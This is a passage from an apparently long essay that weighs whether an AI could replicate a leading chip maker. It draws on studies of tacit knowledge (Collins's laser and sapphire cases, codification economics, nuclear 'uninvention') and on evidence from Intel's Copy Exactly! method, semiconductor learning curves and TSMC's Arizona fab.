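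A better learner can also make do with fewer experiments. When Lee asked Bostrom about the problem of slow trials in 2023, Bostrom replied that a superintelligent system could choose designs that don't depend on precise measurements, the way Lego bricks click into place. This can't fully apply to a replication test that fixes the product in advance, but the system could still choose its experiments well.

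Suppose a new fab needs six rounds of trial wafers, one after another, and each round takes three months in the machines and one month of analysis. The fab would reach a good yield after 6 × (3 + 1) = 24 months. An AI that analysed the results instantly would cut this to 18 months. If it also learned enough from each round to need only three, the time would fall to nine months, because fewer rounds take less machine time. Real fabs run batches in parallel, which shortens the total wait but not the time each batch spends in the machines.

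### Questions of fact

Cotra and Lee both said they would watch the number, price and reliability of humanoid robots over the next few years. Lee considers these robots especially informative because he expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. Trends in robots would help estimate when self-sufficiency will arrive, but the following questions matter more for judging what a failed replication test would show about ability.

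- **How much firm-level know-how can anyone codify?** The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, whose case the Cosmos Institute essay disputes, think AI can codify tacit knowledge from video, language and sensor data. The essay replies that someone must first decide what to record, and that this choice itself draws on tacit knowledge.
- **How long do capable newcomers need?** Lee guesses decades. If the real answer is three or four years, an AI that fails a ten-year test has done worse than people would.
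- **Will companies record and share what they know?** Cotra expects profit to ensure that they do, at least around AI chips. Her critics expect secrecy, privacy law and thin margins to leave large gaps, especially among small suppliers.
- **Does skill at learning transfer from cheap practice to slow, expensive work?** Cotra thinks it may, and Narayanan expects AI to need experience in each kind of organization.
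- **How many physical trials does relearning take?** If even the best experimenter needs almost as many wafer runs as today's engineers do, a short deadline would fail every AI system, whatever its ability.

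## What studies of tacit knowledge found

Sociologists studied how much know-how people can write down, and how capable newcomers manage without that know-how, long before anyone proposed that an AI rebuild a chip maker. From the 1970s, they followed scientists trying to copy one another's equipment, and recorded what the newcomers had read and whom they had talked to. Each case involves few people, but everyone could agree on whether the copy worked.

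The idea of tacit knowledge came from Polanyi, whose version was more radical than the one most people use. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* explains that Polanyi was mainly interested in knowing as an activity. A carpenter driving in a nail concentrates on the nail and has only a background awareness of the hammer. Polanyi thought that words, formulas and maps similarly mean nothing without the reader's unspoken understanding. On this view, a company's records can never be complete, because they always rely on a reader who already understands a good deal. Some readers do understand enough. Physicists use other physicists' papers all the time, and the studies below are about occasions when they couldn't.

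### Building a laser from the literature

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Other groups hadn't got beyond about half that pressure, because at higher pressures the electric discharge that powers the laser tends to collapse into a spark. The new laser became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

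In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how the skill of building a TEA laser spread. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

The British physicists had many written sources on the laser. Most of them first heard of it from a short item in New Scientist in January 1970, and a formal article followed in June. About thirteen papers citing that article then appeared every three months. There were also preprints and internal reports.

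Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins traced twelve such links, and in four of them somebody went to work at the other laboratory for a time. The links usually came from earlier acquaintance. One existed because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of somebody in another department of the source laboratory.

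Every laboratory that passed on the skill of building the laser had a working one of its own. Two people described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article proves you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another physicist told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The builders also didn't know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that physicists at the time thought insignificant. A visiting expert noticed this thanks to his previous experience. Conversely, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be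 machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible, but another filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories would have saved about six months and £2,000 if they had talked to each other about this.

The study doesn't prove that nobody can build such a laser from documents, though people often retell it that way. The physicists could use the telephone, so we can't tell how long they would have needed without it. Collins wrote that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one had been at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. The documents were also improving, and a later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Even so,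 an American group that set out to follow it telephoned its authors first and changed the electrode material as a result.

In 1975 Collins and the physicist R. G. Harrison published a paper on building a TEA laser, which is also one of three case studies in Collins's book on scientific replication, *Changing Order* (1985). The other two, on gravitational radiation and the paranormal, show why the laser was a convenient case. When scientists dispute whether an effect exists, a failed replication may mean that the experimenter is incompetent or that the effect isn't real, and nobody can say which until they agree about the effect. With a laser, they can judge a replication by whether it works, and the same is true of a fab.

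### Measuring how long sapphire rings

The quality factor, or Q, of a sapphire crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If the crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the vibration shrinks to about 37% of its starting size in *Q*/(π*f*) seconds. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University reported Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸. Other physicists wanted sapphire mirrors for detecting gravitational waves, but none of them could measure a Q above about 5 × 10⁷. These small crystals vibrate about 40,000 times a second, so this decay takes about 53 minutes at the highest Moscow value and less than seven minutes at the highest Western one.

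Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a group at Glasgow University finally measured a high quality factor (Q) in sapphire. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it but never measured a Q above 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the piece had never been as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 and worked with them for 90 hours in one week, and they measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow team soon repeated the result at Stanford without any of the Russians present.

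The difficulty was hanging the crystal without letting its energy leak away. The Glasgow physicists had used steel piano wire, while Chekhov used a much shorter length of fine Chinese silk thread. For trial runs, he spent half as long pumping air out of the chamber, because a rough vacuum was good enough to learn from. The thread also needed a little grease, so he ran it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Grease from some of the Glasgow physicists worked better than grease from others, and one notebook entry reads "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease". Above all, they learned patience from Chekhov, who would go on changing small things for days, while they had been accepting a result after a morning's runs.

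The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, already mentioned the film of fat and even suggested pork fat. It also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take that for a simplified sketch. The Western physicists had access to these facts but didn't know which ones were important.

Collins lists five reasons why a visit can teach what a paper doesn't. First, the paper may leave something out because the host is hiding it or the journal didn't have room. Second, host and visitor may pay attention to different things, so the visitor doesn't ask about something the host doesn't mention. Third, some things are easy to show but hard to describe, such as how much grease is enough. Fourth, the host may do something important without realizing it, and the visitor copies the habit. Fifth, people may have abilities they can't explain at all, like speaking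 their native language grammatically. Collins found that no knowledge of this fifth kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups had the same broad scientific training.

So somebody could have put into words, or at least demonstrated, most of the knowledge that the West lacked for about twenty years. Once the two groups worked together, the transfer took three weeks, spread over a year. As with the laser, contact was probably the quickest route but not the only one. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently confirmed the Russian results, using tungsten wire.

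A few days in Moscow also led the Glasgow group to trust the Russian measurements, so they kept going through months of failure. Collins quotes a physicist who used to build helium-neon lasers and said that only someone who knew they worked would have had the patience to get one started. Anyone trying to rebuild TSMC would also know from the start that it can be done, but not how many attempts each step takes. Collins suggested that scientists publish how many runs their first success took and how many each new sample still takes.

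### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, only one of which he still considered mysterious. Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes him saying that Polanyi had made the subject "seem more mysterious than it is".

**Relational** tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people deal with each other. They keep secrets, don't know what the other person needs to hear, or have never had a reason to write something down. People could in principle write down any piece of it with enough effort, but not all of it at once. The silk thread, the banister rail and Lee's examples of settings for specific machines belong here. An AI system could learn this knowledge if someone recorded it, or work it out by experiment.

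**Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. Scientists could describe the mechanics, but she couldn't use their equations fast enough to stay upright. A machine doesn't have that limitation, so Collins sees no obstacle in principle to building one that balances a bicycle. A technician's touch when seating a delicate part in a fab is probably another example. The bread machine shows that engineers can sometimes reproduce the result of a skill, such as the baker's twist, with different movements.

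**Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living there. Riding a bicycle in traffic, for example, takes balance but also an understanding of what other road users expect, which varies between cities and changes over time. Collins thinks that nobody knows how to write this knowledge down or build a machine that has it. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, summarizes Collins's picture of individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. In this account, machines can't do things that depend on interpreting a social situation. Collins has since considered what language models mean for this view.

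How much of a chip maker's know-how is of each kind therefore matters a great deal, but the categories alone don't determine this. Four of the five reasons in the sapphire paper look relational. Yet according to Taber, Collins's book treats the craft knowledge that laboratories exchange through staff as an example of collective knowledge. If shop-floor knowledge is relational, records or experiments could supply what an AI lacks, but if it is collective, the AI might have to take part in the life of a firm before it could run one.

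Other sociologists doubt that Collins's scheme is as clear-cut as it appears. Pinch (2013) questions some of his empirical examples and the conclusions he draws from them. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that people have used the line between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour disputes and to protect the autonomy of professions. Skilled workers gain if employers believe that no manual could replace them, and employers gain if they can show that one could. Lynch recommends studying how people use the distinction in particular conflicts, and these competing interests are a good reason to be careful with either side's account of what a fab technician knows.

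### Whether people could uninvent nuclear weapons

Lee imagined that all the chip workers vanished. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked a similar question about nuclear weapons in the American Journal of Sociology. They thought the designers had learned a great deal by doing the work, and that people overlook this when they make the common claim that the world can't uninvent the bomb because the physics is in the textbooks.

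According to an article in The Independent that summarized part of this research, physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part. Edward Teller remembered that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join the new Los Alamos laboratory because its job would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

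MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nuclear weapons design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the judgement of experienced designers would disappear as they died. A country that later wanted the weapons would have to partly reinvent them, even if it had the documents. They called this uninvention, but only in a qualified sense. They argued that even a ban on testing might gradually erode the knowledge. Scholars of disarmament still use the idea. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making a dismantled weapons complex hard to rebuild, alongside changes to institutions, materials and the way people talk about the weapons.

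An American experiment in the 1960s seems to point the other way. Nautilus describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory tested whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without help. The laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about the subject and let them use only unclassified sources. They produced a design.

The experiment is strong evidence against the view that only an apprentice can learn to do such work. Three capable people used reasoning and a library to replace a good deal of closely guarded knowledge. But they produced a design on paper, and the staff at Los Alamos had spent much of their effort on turning ideas into working hardware. MacKenzie and Spinardi could accept the result and still say that building a weapon requires skills that reading doesn't supply. Designing a weapon and building one are different tests, much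 as designing a chip differs from manufacturing one.

The experiment also favours Cotra's view of Lee's scenario. Its participants were intelligent newcomers without access to any expert in the field, and they got further than they should have if a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument were true. If an AI couldn't do the equivalent for chips, with far more published literature available, its failure would need an explanation.

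### Unwritten because writing costs money

Economists have been more sceptical about tacit knowledge. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued that their colleagues had started to label any uncodified knowledge as tacit, and then to treat it as uncodifiable. Much of this knowledge, they said, is unwritten because nobody would gain enough from writing it down.

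Cowan and colleagues' argument, as Kimble describes it, depends on the idea of a codebook, an agreed set of terms and rules that lets people interpret a document. Some knowledge is already in a codebook. Some is impossible to articulate, and they set this aside as "not very interesting". They divide the remaining knowledge, which people could articulate but haven't, into two cases. In one, no codebook exists. In the other, a codebook exists but the group knows it so well that nobody opens it any more, so an observer watching them work concludes that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues thought many well-known studies had made this mistake.

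When no codebook exists, whether people create one will depend, they wrote, "on the perceived costs and benefits". Suppose that it takes engineers 1,000 hours to write up how they run one process, and that this saves each new colleague 50 hours of learning. Writing it up pays once it has more than 20 readers. If the fab trains five people a year and replaces the process after three years, it will have 15 readers, and the knowledge will sensibly stay in people's heads. If the company opens a second fab and has 30 new people to train, it should write. Nothing about the knowledge has changed. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

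On this view, whether knowledge stays tacit depends on prices, which change. An earlier paper, *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997), divided codification into building a model, creating a language and writing the messages. It argued that new technology had generally made these steps cheaper and the result more valuable. If an AI tool halved the cost of writing up the process above, 10 readers would be enough. Cotra's expectation that companies will train AI on what their workers know is a similar forecast, and it can be right even if much of the knowledge in today's fabs is unwritten.

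Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, objected on three grounds to stretching the definition of what people can codify. First, they said that any discussion of codification has to separate knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill and competence (know-how), since a written description of a skill is not the skill itself. Second, they said that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its characteristics, and that most useful knowledge is a mixture of codified and tacit. Third, they rejected what they saw as an unstated assumption that codification is always progress. They concluded that the stretched definition had little practical use for innovation policy or for managing knowledge.

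Companies' experience gives their last point some support. Kimble mentions that Xerox's early attempts to manage its knowledge recorded how the company thought the work should go and left out the improvised practice that later turned out to be vital. Keeping a codebook up to date also costs money, especially where the work keeps changing. And written secrets are easier to copy, so a chip maker might choose not to record something even when doing so would cost little.

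The laser and sapphire studies partly support each side of this dispute. The sceptics' complaint about codebooks that nobody opens doesn't apply well to them, because Collins studied people who had the papers and still failed, rather than inferring tacit knowledge from the absence of manuals. But much of what was missing would fit in a few lines, as the sceptics would expect. Their account works least well for the things that people did without realizing they mattered. The owner whose laser happened to have the right transformer couldn't judge whether that was worth writing down, because he didn't know it. In cases like this the main difficulty is finding out what matters, and the obvious way to do that is to run experiments.

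*The "codification debate" revisited* (Balconi, 2007) describes the economists' debate as stalled and argues that nobody can say how codifiable tacit knowledge is without first saying which type they mean. Jonathan Perraton and Iona Tarrant argued that the term "tacit knowledge" often only renames what it is supposed to explain. Foss (2007) recommended their paper on an economics blog, in *More on Tacit Knowledge*. By their argument, attributing TSMC's high yields to tacit knowledge explains nothing if the yields are the only evidence for that knowledge. Anyone who makes Lee's objection to a replication test should be able to name some of the missing knowledge, or show what happened when the people who held it left.

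### From small laboratories to large firms

A handful of people built each TEA laser, and several fit in one room. TSMC employs tens of thousands of people, so we should ask which of Collins's findings are likely to carry over.

The number of details a newcomer could miss grows with complexity. Suppose a team without outside help has a 99% chance of working out each hidden detail before a deadline, independently of the others. It would find all of them about 90% of the time if there were ten, but less than 1% of the time if there were 500. Chip yields are hard to raise for the same reason. The calculation overstates the difficulty, though, because a fab that gets one detail wrong usually loses yield without failing completely, and a large organization can have many teams searching at once. The effect of physical experiments on the timetable matters more than the number of details.

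Scale also helps the copier, because big firms codify more. A company that runs the same process millions of times has more reason to turn it into specifications and machine settings than a university physicist has to document a single laser. *Tacitness, codification of technological knowledge and the organisation of industry* (Balconi, 2002) studied the steel, semiconductor and mechanical engineering industries and described a wave of codification over the previous two decades. Tacit knowledge was still crucial, but it now complemented a codified base and consisted of things like knowing how to approach a problem and interpret data. These industries are closer to TSMC than Collins's laboratories are, and their remaining tacit knowledge was more analytical and less manual.

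Buying equipment can sometimes substitute for learning the know-how needed to build it. One British laboratory gave up on building a TEA laser and bought one from a Canadian firm. Fabs also buy much of their know-how in the form of machines from equipment makers. Lee's scenario leaves the machines in place, so it also leaves the know-how that manufacturers built into them.

Collins warned that his laser builders were not typical scientists. Their field was new, so nobody had learned its tricks as a student, and they worked with apparatus, where missing knowledge shows up quickly. The leading edge of chipmaking is also new, because each generation of chips brings problems that nobody has met. The problems of older generations are familiar, and a newcomer could get more of what it needs from textbooks, patents and retired engineers. We would learn much less about missing knowledge from a replication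 test on a 20-year-old process than from one on the latest process.

None of these studies examines how a large organization coordinates its work. The Glasgow physicists had to learn one measurement from one visitor, whereas a chip maker's production engineer relies on colleagues in several departments. *Forms of Knowledge, Modes of Innovation and Innovation Systems* (Berg Jensen, Johnson and colleagues) comes closer. It distinguishes firms that innovate mainly through formal research from those that rely on learning by doing, using and interacting, and finds that firms strong in both did best at developing new products. This suggests that a firm's records and its working relationships each supply something the other lacks, but it doesn't show how long a newcomer would need to rebuild the relationships from the records.

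Few empirical studies measure tacit knowledge directly. SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions and organizations, attributed this to how personal and fleeting the knowledge is when it discussed a 2016 paper by David Chan. Chan compared pairs of trainee doctors who had similar formal knowledge but different amounts of experience. He used hospital spending as the outcome, which the society's reviewer found problematic. Chip factories have a better measure, since engineers record yield every day. Chip makers have also tried to reproduce their own factories with all the documents and many of the original people available. Their results show more about how well know-how transfers within a large firm than studies of laser replication do.

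## How well chip makers copy their own factories

Chip makers regularly move a manufacturing process from one of their own fabs to another, and conditions for transferring know-how are rarely better. The same company owns both fabs, so nobody gains by keeping secrets. The receiving engineers have the full documents, and the people who developed the process want them to succeed. If copying is hard even under these conditions, an outsider's failure is weak evidence about the outsider's intelligence. If it is easy, it still matters whether it succeeded because of the documents or because of the people.

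Engineers usually work out the steps of a process in a development fab, and larger production fabs then take it over. Each generation of chips has smaller features than the last. Engineers used to name the generations in microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and now name them in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

### Intel's early transfers

When Intel moved a manufacturing process to another factory in the 1980s, it treated the move as a chance to improve the process. A small group of experts handled the transfer with few ground rules. The factory could buy newer machines, switch suppliers or change the recipes (the machine settings for each step). If it already made other chips, its engineers adapted the new process to the way they worked. The process had few enough variables that the experts could usually find out why something had gone wrong.

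Matching the finished devices to the originals while changing how they were made stopped working as chips became more complex. Most teams took this approach for the 1-micron generation. The first production factory, which was new, got yields close to those of the development fab. Two others, which already made different chips, changed many machines and settings, and a task force needed several months to raise their yields. By then the first factory had moved further ahead. At the 0.8-micron generation, a reliability fault delayed a new factory and a new product for three months, and reaching equivalent yields took about a year.

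*Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), an MIT thesis based on work at Intel, describes a pattern known as the "Intel U", in which yield was high at the development fab, dropped when the process moved to another fab, and eventually recovered. With product lifecycles of three to four years, a slow recovery used up much of the time in which Intel could sell the chip.

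Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later became its chairman, recalled the same period in *Copy Exactly* (2009), a talk recorded for Stanford eCorner. He said Intel had half a dozen large factories that nominally used the same technology but had different machines and recipes, and that moving a product from one to another was "next to impossible". Gasser (1998) wrote in an Intel paper, *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, that uncontrolled innovation by engineers limited output at the 1-micron generation.

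The engineers at these Intel factories could consult the people who had developed the process, but the factories still lost yield because capable engineers changed things that nobody knew were important. As features shrank, barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water began to affect the results. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect. An engineer writing a specification would have had no reason to mention the hose, just as the owner of one of Collins's lasers had no reason to mention his transformer.

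### Copy Exactly!

In the early 1990s, Intel adopted a method called Copy Exactly! for its 0.5-micron generation. A factory receiving a process from another had to copy everything that might affect the process or the way people ran it. It could depart from the original only if copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. European factories, for example, had to allow for a different electricity supply.

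Engineers checked the copy at four levels:

1. **Physical inputs.** They matched gas flows, temperatures, pressures and electrical power, and also the installation of each machine, down to the diameter of its pipes, the number of bends in them and the version of its software.
2. **The result of each step.** They compared measurements such as the thickness, composition and electrical resistance of each film.
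3. **Test structures.** They built simple devices on the wafer, such as capacitors and long winding wires, to see whether groups of steps worked together.
4. **Finished chips.** They compared the characteristics of the products themselves.

The engineers used statistical tests at each level and moved on only when the two fabs matched. If the fabs didn't match, the engineers had to find the cause and could not compensate by adjusting something else. Suppose a film came out too thin. Running the machine longer might correct the thickness, but the extra heat could change a property that nobody was measuring.

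Many engineers found this hard to accept, and Intel gave them a list of questions and answers. One question was whether a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line would be acceptable if the pressure stayed the same. The answer was no, because the pressure might match under ideal conditions but differ as the equipment aged or the surroundings changed. Barrett told the 21 senior managers whose authority he was reducing that they could vote on the plan, but he had 22 votes.

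Intel's yield records changed sharply when two new 0.5-micron factories matched the yield of the development line. All three then improved together. By the 0.25-micron generation, Intel could routinely expect a new factory to match the original from the first test wafer.

Faults also became easier to find. When a subtle problem appeared in the chips' metal lines, the engineers only had to check the few places where the new factory differed from the old one. They identified two possible causes and, within a week, used an experiment on test wafers to trace the problem to a typing error in a recipe. Intel estimated that the older approach would have taken many weeks.

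Copying a fab closely makes faults easier to trace, because the number of possible causes grows faster than the number of differences between the fabs. If two fabs differ in 20 ways, and a fault could come from any one difference or any pair of them, engineers have 20 + 190 = 210 possible causes to consider. With two differences, they have three.

Intel employees reported these results about their own method, and the company changed other things over the same years. Barrett had led groups of executives around Japanese chip factories in the mid-1980s, and he credited Intel's recovery by 1990 partly to training everyone in statistical quality control. Still, the gap between factories fell from about a year to nothing while the chips were becoming harder to make. General improvements in discipline would have helped the original factory too, so they seem unlikely to explain most of that change.

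Copy Exactly! also shows that a company can transfer know-how that nobody has put into words. An engineer can install a hose of the same length without knowing that the length matters. This addresses one of the worst problems Collins found, that experts can do something important without realizing it. But the method requires a working factory to copy and permission to measure everything in it. An AI system could use the same approach if it had access to a running TSMC fab, but not if it started from textbooks. In Lee's thought experiment about the vanished workers, the hoses are still in place, but nobody is left to show how to maintain the machines.

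Intel warned that the method shouldn't be used to develop new processes, because the discipline that makes copying reliable would suppress the creativity that development requires. An AI that reproduced a fab perfectly this way might therefore have shown great care and persistence without showing that it could design the next generation of the process.

### The engineers behind the documents

Intel's development and production fabs shared one set of specifications, so nobody had to keep a second version up to date. Engineers from both fabs also inspected the two lines and wrote up every difference. They had to introduce each later improvement at every site, normally within a week of one another.

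Fong describes how Intel controlled changes to its factories in 1997 and 1998. An engineer who wanted to change anything had to write a paper giving the reason, the risks and a test plan. Intel's committees reviewed more than 75 such papers a week. Before a paper reached the final committee, it needed the support of a team with at least one engineer from every factory using the same process.

Fong took one proposal through this system. Some of Intel's furnaces could hold the next batch of wafers in a rack inside the machine and load it automatically. The team had to decide whether the furnace should start the next batch immediately or wait until somebody had measured the last one. Starting immediately saved time, but if the furnace drifted out of specification, Intel would lose two batches instead of one. Engineers at the development fab favoured starting immediately, partly because they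 had done so before. The other factories thought it too risky, and the team chose to wait.

A reviewer then wanted evidence that the wafers wouldn't collect dust while they waited in the rack. Intel had used such racks for two generations of chips, but none of its papers contained data on this. Fong ran an experiment and found no significant difference. Another engineer wondered whether heat from the furnace might grow oxide on the waiting wafers. Fong's group split a lot of 25 wafers, left 13 in the rack and 12 outside it, and found no growth.

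One of the most thoroughly documented factories in the world had gaps in its documents, which experienced people noticed. Each question took only a small experiment to answer, and a newcomer could have run the same experiments if it had known what to ask. But an engineer can ask thousands of such questions about a fab, and experience narrows them down. A replication test might measure, among other things, how well an AI could narrow them down without experience of fabs.

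Research on other chip makers points in a similar direction. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the fab where they developed it, so a company effectively loses that knowledge when it moves the process to another fab. Companies introduced new technologies more successfully when they had dedicated development facilities, when those facilities were close to the production fab, and when the two had the same equipment. Duplicating the equipment also transfers the know-how built into it. Being close probably helps because people can visit each other, though the finding doesn't prove this.

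The same research found that a new process slowed the improvement of the processes already running in a fab, because it took scarce engineers away to fix its problems. Yield therefore doesn't rise automatically as a fab makes more chips. Engineers have to look for the cause of each loss, so a shortage of them limits how fast yield improves. An AI that could do the work of as many good engineers as the fab needed would remove that limit, although it would still have to wait for wafers to be processed.

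### What a poor start costs

A fab that has just received a process may have a much higher defect density than the original fab did. Defect density is the number of flaws per square centimetre of wafer that can ruin a chip.

The simplest way to turn it into a yield is to assume that flaws fall at random. If a chip has area *A* and the defect density is *D*, it will have *A* × *D* flaws on average, and the chance that it has none is

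yield = exp(−*A* × *D*).

Suppose two fabs receive the same process, and one starts with ten times the defect density of the other. For a chip of 1 cm², a density of 0.1 per cm² gives a yield of about 90%, and a density of 1.0 gives about 37%. The company spends the same on each wafer, so a working chip costs about two and a half times as much at the worse fab. The difference is much greater for large chips. At 4 cm², the better fab gets a yield of 67% and the worse one less than 2%. (Real flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the formula predicts.)

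A replication test that asked an AI to reproduce a small chip would pass a fab that was very bad at making large AI processors. The test's designer would also need to know the defect density at which transfers between human-run fabs usually start. An AI that started at 1.0 would look like a failure if companies typically started at 0.1, but not if they typically started at 1.0 too.

### Learning from experience

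Yields rise with practice. Early in the life of a memory chip, as many as 90% of the chips may be faulty, and later fewer than 10%. Economists describe this with a learning curve. If *Q* is the total number of chips a firm has made so far, its cost per chip is

*c*(*Q*) = *c*₁ × *Q*^(−*b*),

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how quickly cost falls. If cost falls by 20% every time total output doubles, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, and *b* is about 0.32. A firm with 100 times less experience than its rival would have a cost per chip 100^0.32 times as high, or about 4.4 times. On this reckoning, a newcomer who had merely started production would be far from matching TSMC.

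Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested how well such a curve fits, using quarterly shipments of memory chips by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. The firms kept their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares with a standard model of competition. Costs fell by 20% per doubling on average, which supports the example, but the figure ranged from 10% to 27% between types of chip. At 10%, the inexperienced firm's costs would be about twice its rival's, and at 27% about eight times.

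They also found that a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one. Its effective experience is roughly its own output plus 0.3 times everyone else's.

Suppose the established firm has made 100 million chips, the newcomer has made one million, and nobody else makes them. If each chip made by another firm counts as 0.3 of a firm's own, the newcomer's effective experience is 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 31 million chips, and the established firm's is just over 100 million. The newcomer's costs are then about 1.5 times its rival's, compared with 4.4 times if firms learned only from their own production. If other firms have made another 200 million chips, the newcomer's costs are about 20% higher than its rival's.

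Much of an industry's experience seems to reach competitors, which is encouraging for anyone who expects an AI to replicate a chip maker. But Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how it reached them. It could have spread through joint ventures, engineers who changed jobs, or engineers at different firms who helped each other, all of which involve people who know the work. If most of it spread that way, an AI with only the published record would get less than 0.3 of the benefit.

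Their data also couldn't show how well experience moves between two plants of the same firm, and they quote experts who disagreed. IBM engineers wrote in 1982 that their plants in Sindelfingen and Burlington regularly compared the causes of lost yield on the same memory chip, and that yields rose at both. Yui Kimura, writing in 1988 about the Japanese industry, thought learning transferred only partly, because yield often depends on conditions in a particular plant. Intel's history suggests both could be right. Local conditions got in the way of the transfer, and Intel worked hard to make conditions the same across its plants.

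Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found an effect large enough to matter in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven new firms entered despite their lack of experience, and five others left. Old know-how loses value quickly, so a newcomer does better to start when everyone else is also learning. For the same reason, an AI trained on a company's records from the last generation may know less about the current one than you would expect from the number of records.

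### The price of hurrying

The economist David Teece studied technology transfer in a wider range of industries. *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) measures the cost of a transfer as the value of all the resources a company uses to get a manufacturing technology working in a plant in another country. This measure counts moving know-how as a cost even when the company already owns the know-how and has every document.

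Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on twenty projects that set up plants abroad with American technology, and found that finishing sooner cost more. He measured this with an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which cost rises when a company shortens the schedule by 1%. Halving the time doubles the cost if the elasticity is 1 and quadruples it if the elasticity is 2. The elasticities were higher for technologies that nobody had yet used commercially.

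These projects are old, but the pattern matters for a test with a deadline. Transferring TSMC's newest process on a short deadline would be expensive because the process is new and the work is rushed. A process that fabs have run for years would be cheaper to move in a hurry. The test's designer has to fix the budget as well as the deadline, because an AI with unlimited money could save time by running more wafers in parallel.

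### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's project in Phoenix is the largest current attempt by a chip maker to copy itself. TSMC announced it in 2020 and planned to start making chips there in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed the start to 2025. He said there weren't enough workers skilled enough to install equipment in a chip factory, and that TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. A year later, about half of TSMC's 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan.

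The missing know-how at that point was mainly about construction and installation. Once the machines were running, the process itself seems to have transferred well. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said the yield in trial production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. A company has reason to publicize a good result, but the fab's later record fits the claim. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, the fab was increasing production and contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. By December it was supplying Apple at a rate of 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

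Chips cost more to make at TSMC's Arizona fab than in Taiwan, though the gap is smaller than many people expected. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost her company more than 5% but less than 20% extra. Even if inexperience caused all of a 20% premium, and wages, construction and suppliers caused none of it, the learning curve implies that the Arizona fab would be performing like one with more than half of the Taiwanese fabs' accumulated experience. It had made only a tiny fraction of their output, so most of what TSMC had learned must have moved with the process. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but they would have to be very misleading to overturn this conclusion.

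For its US expansion, TSMC moved a process that its Taiwanese fabs already ran at full scale, along with many of the people. The project therefore can't show how much TSMC could have achieved with the documents and machines alone. Even so, *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) reports that restoring technical expertise the United States lost long ago made the expansion harder.

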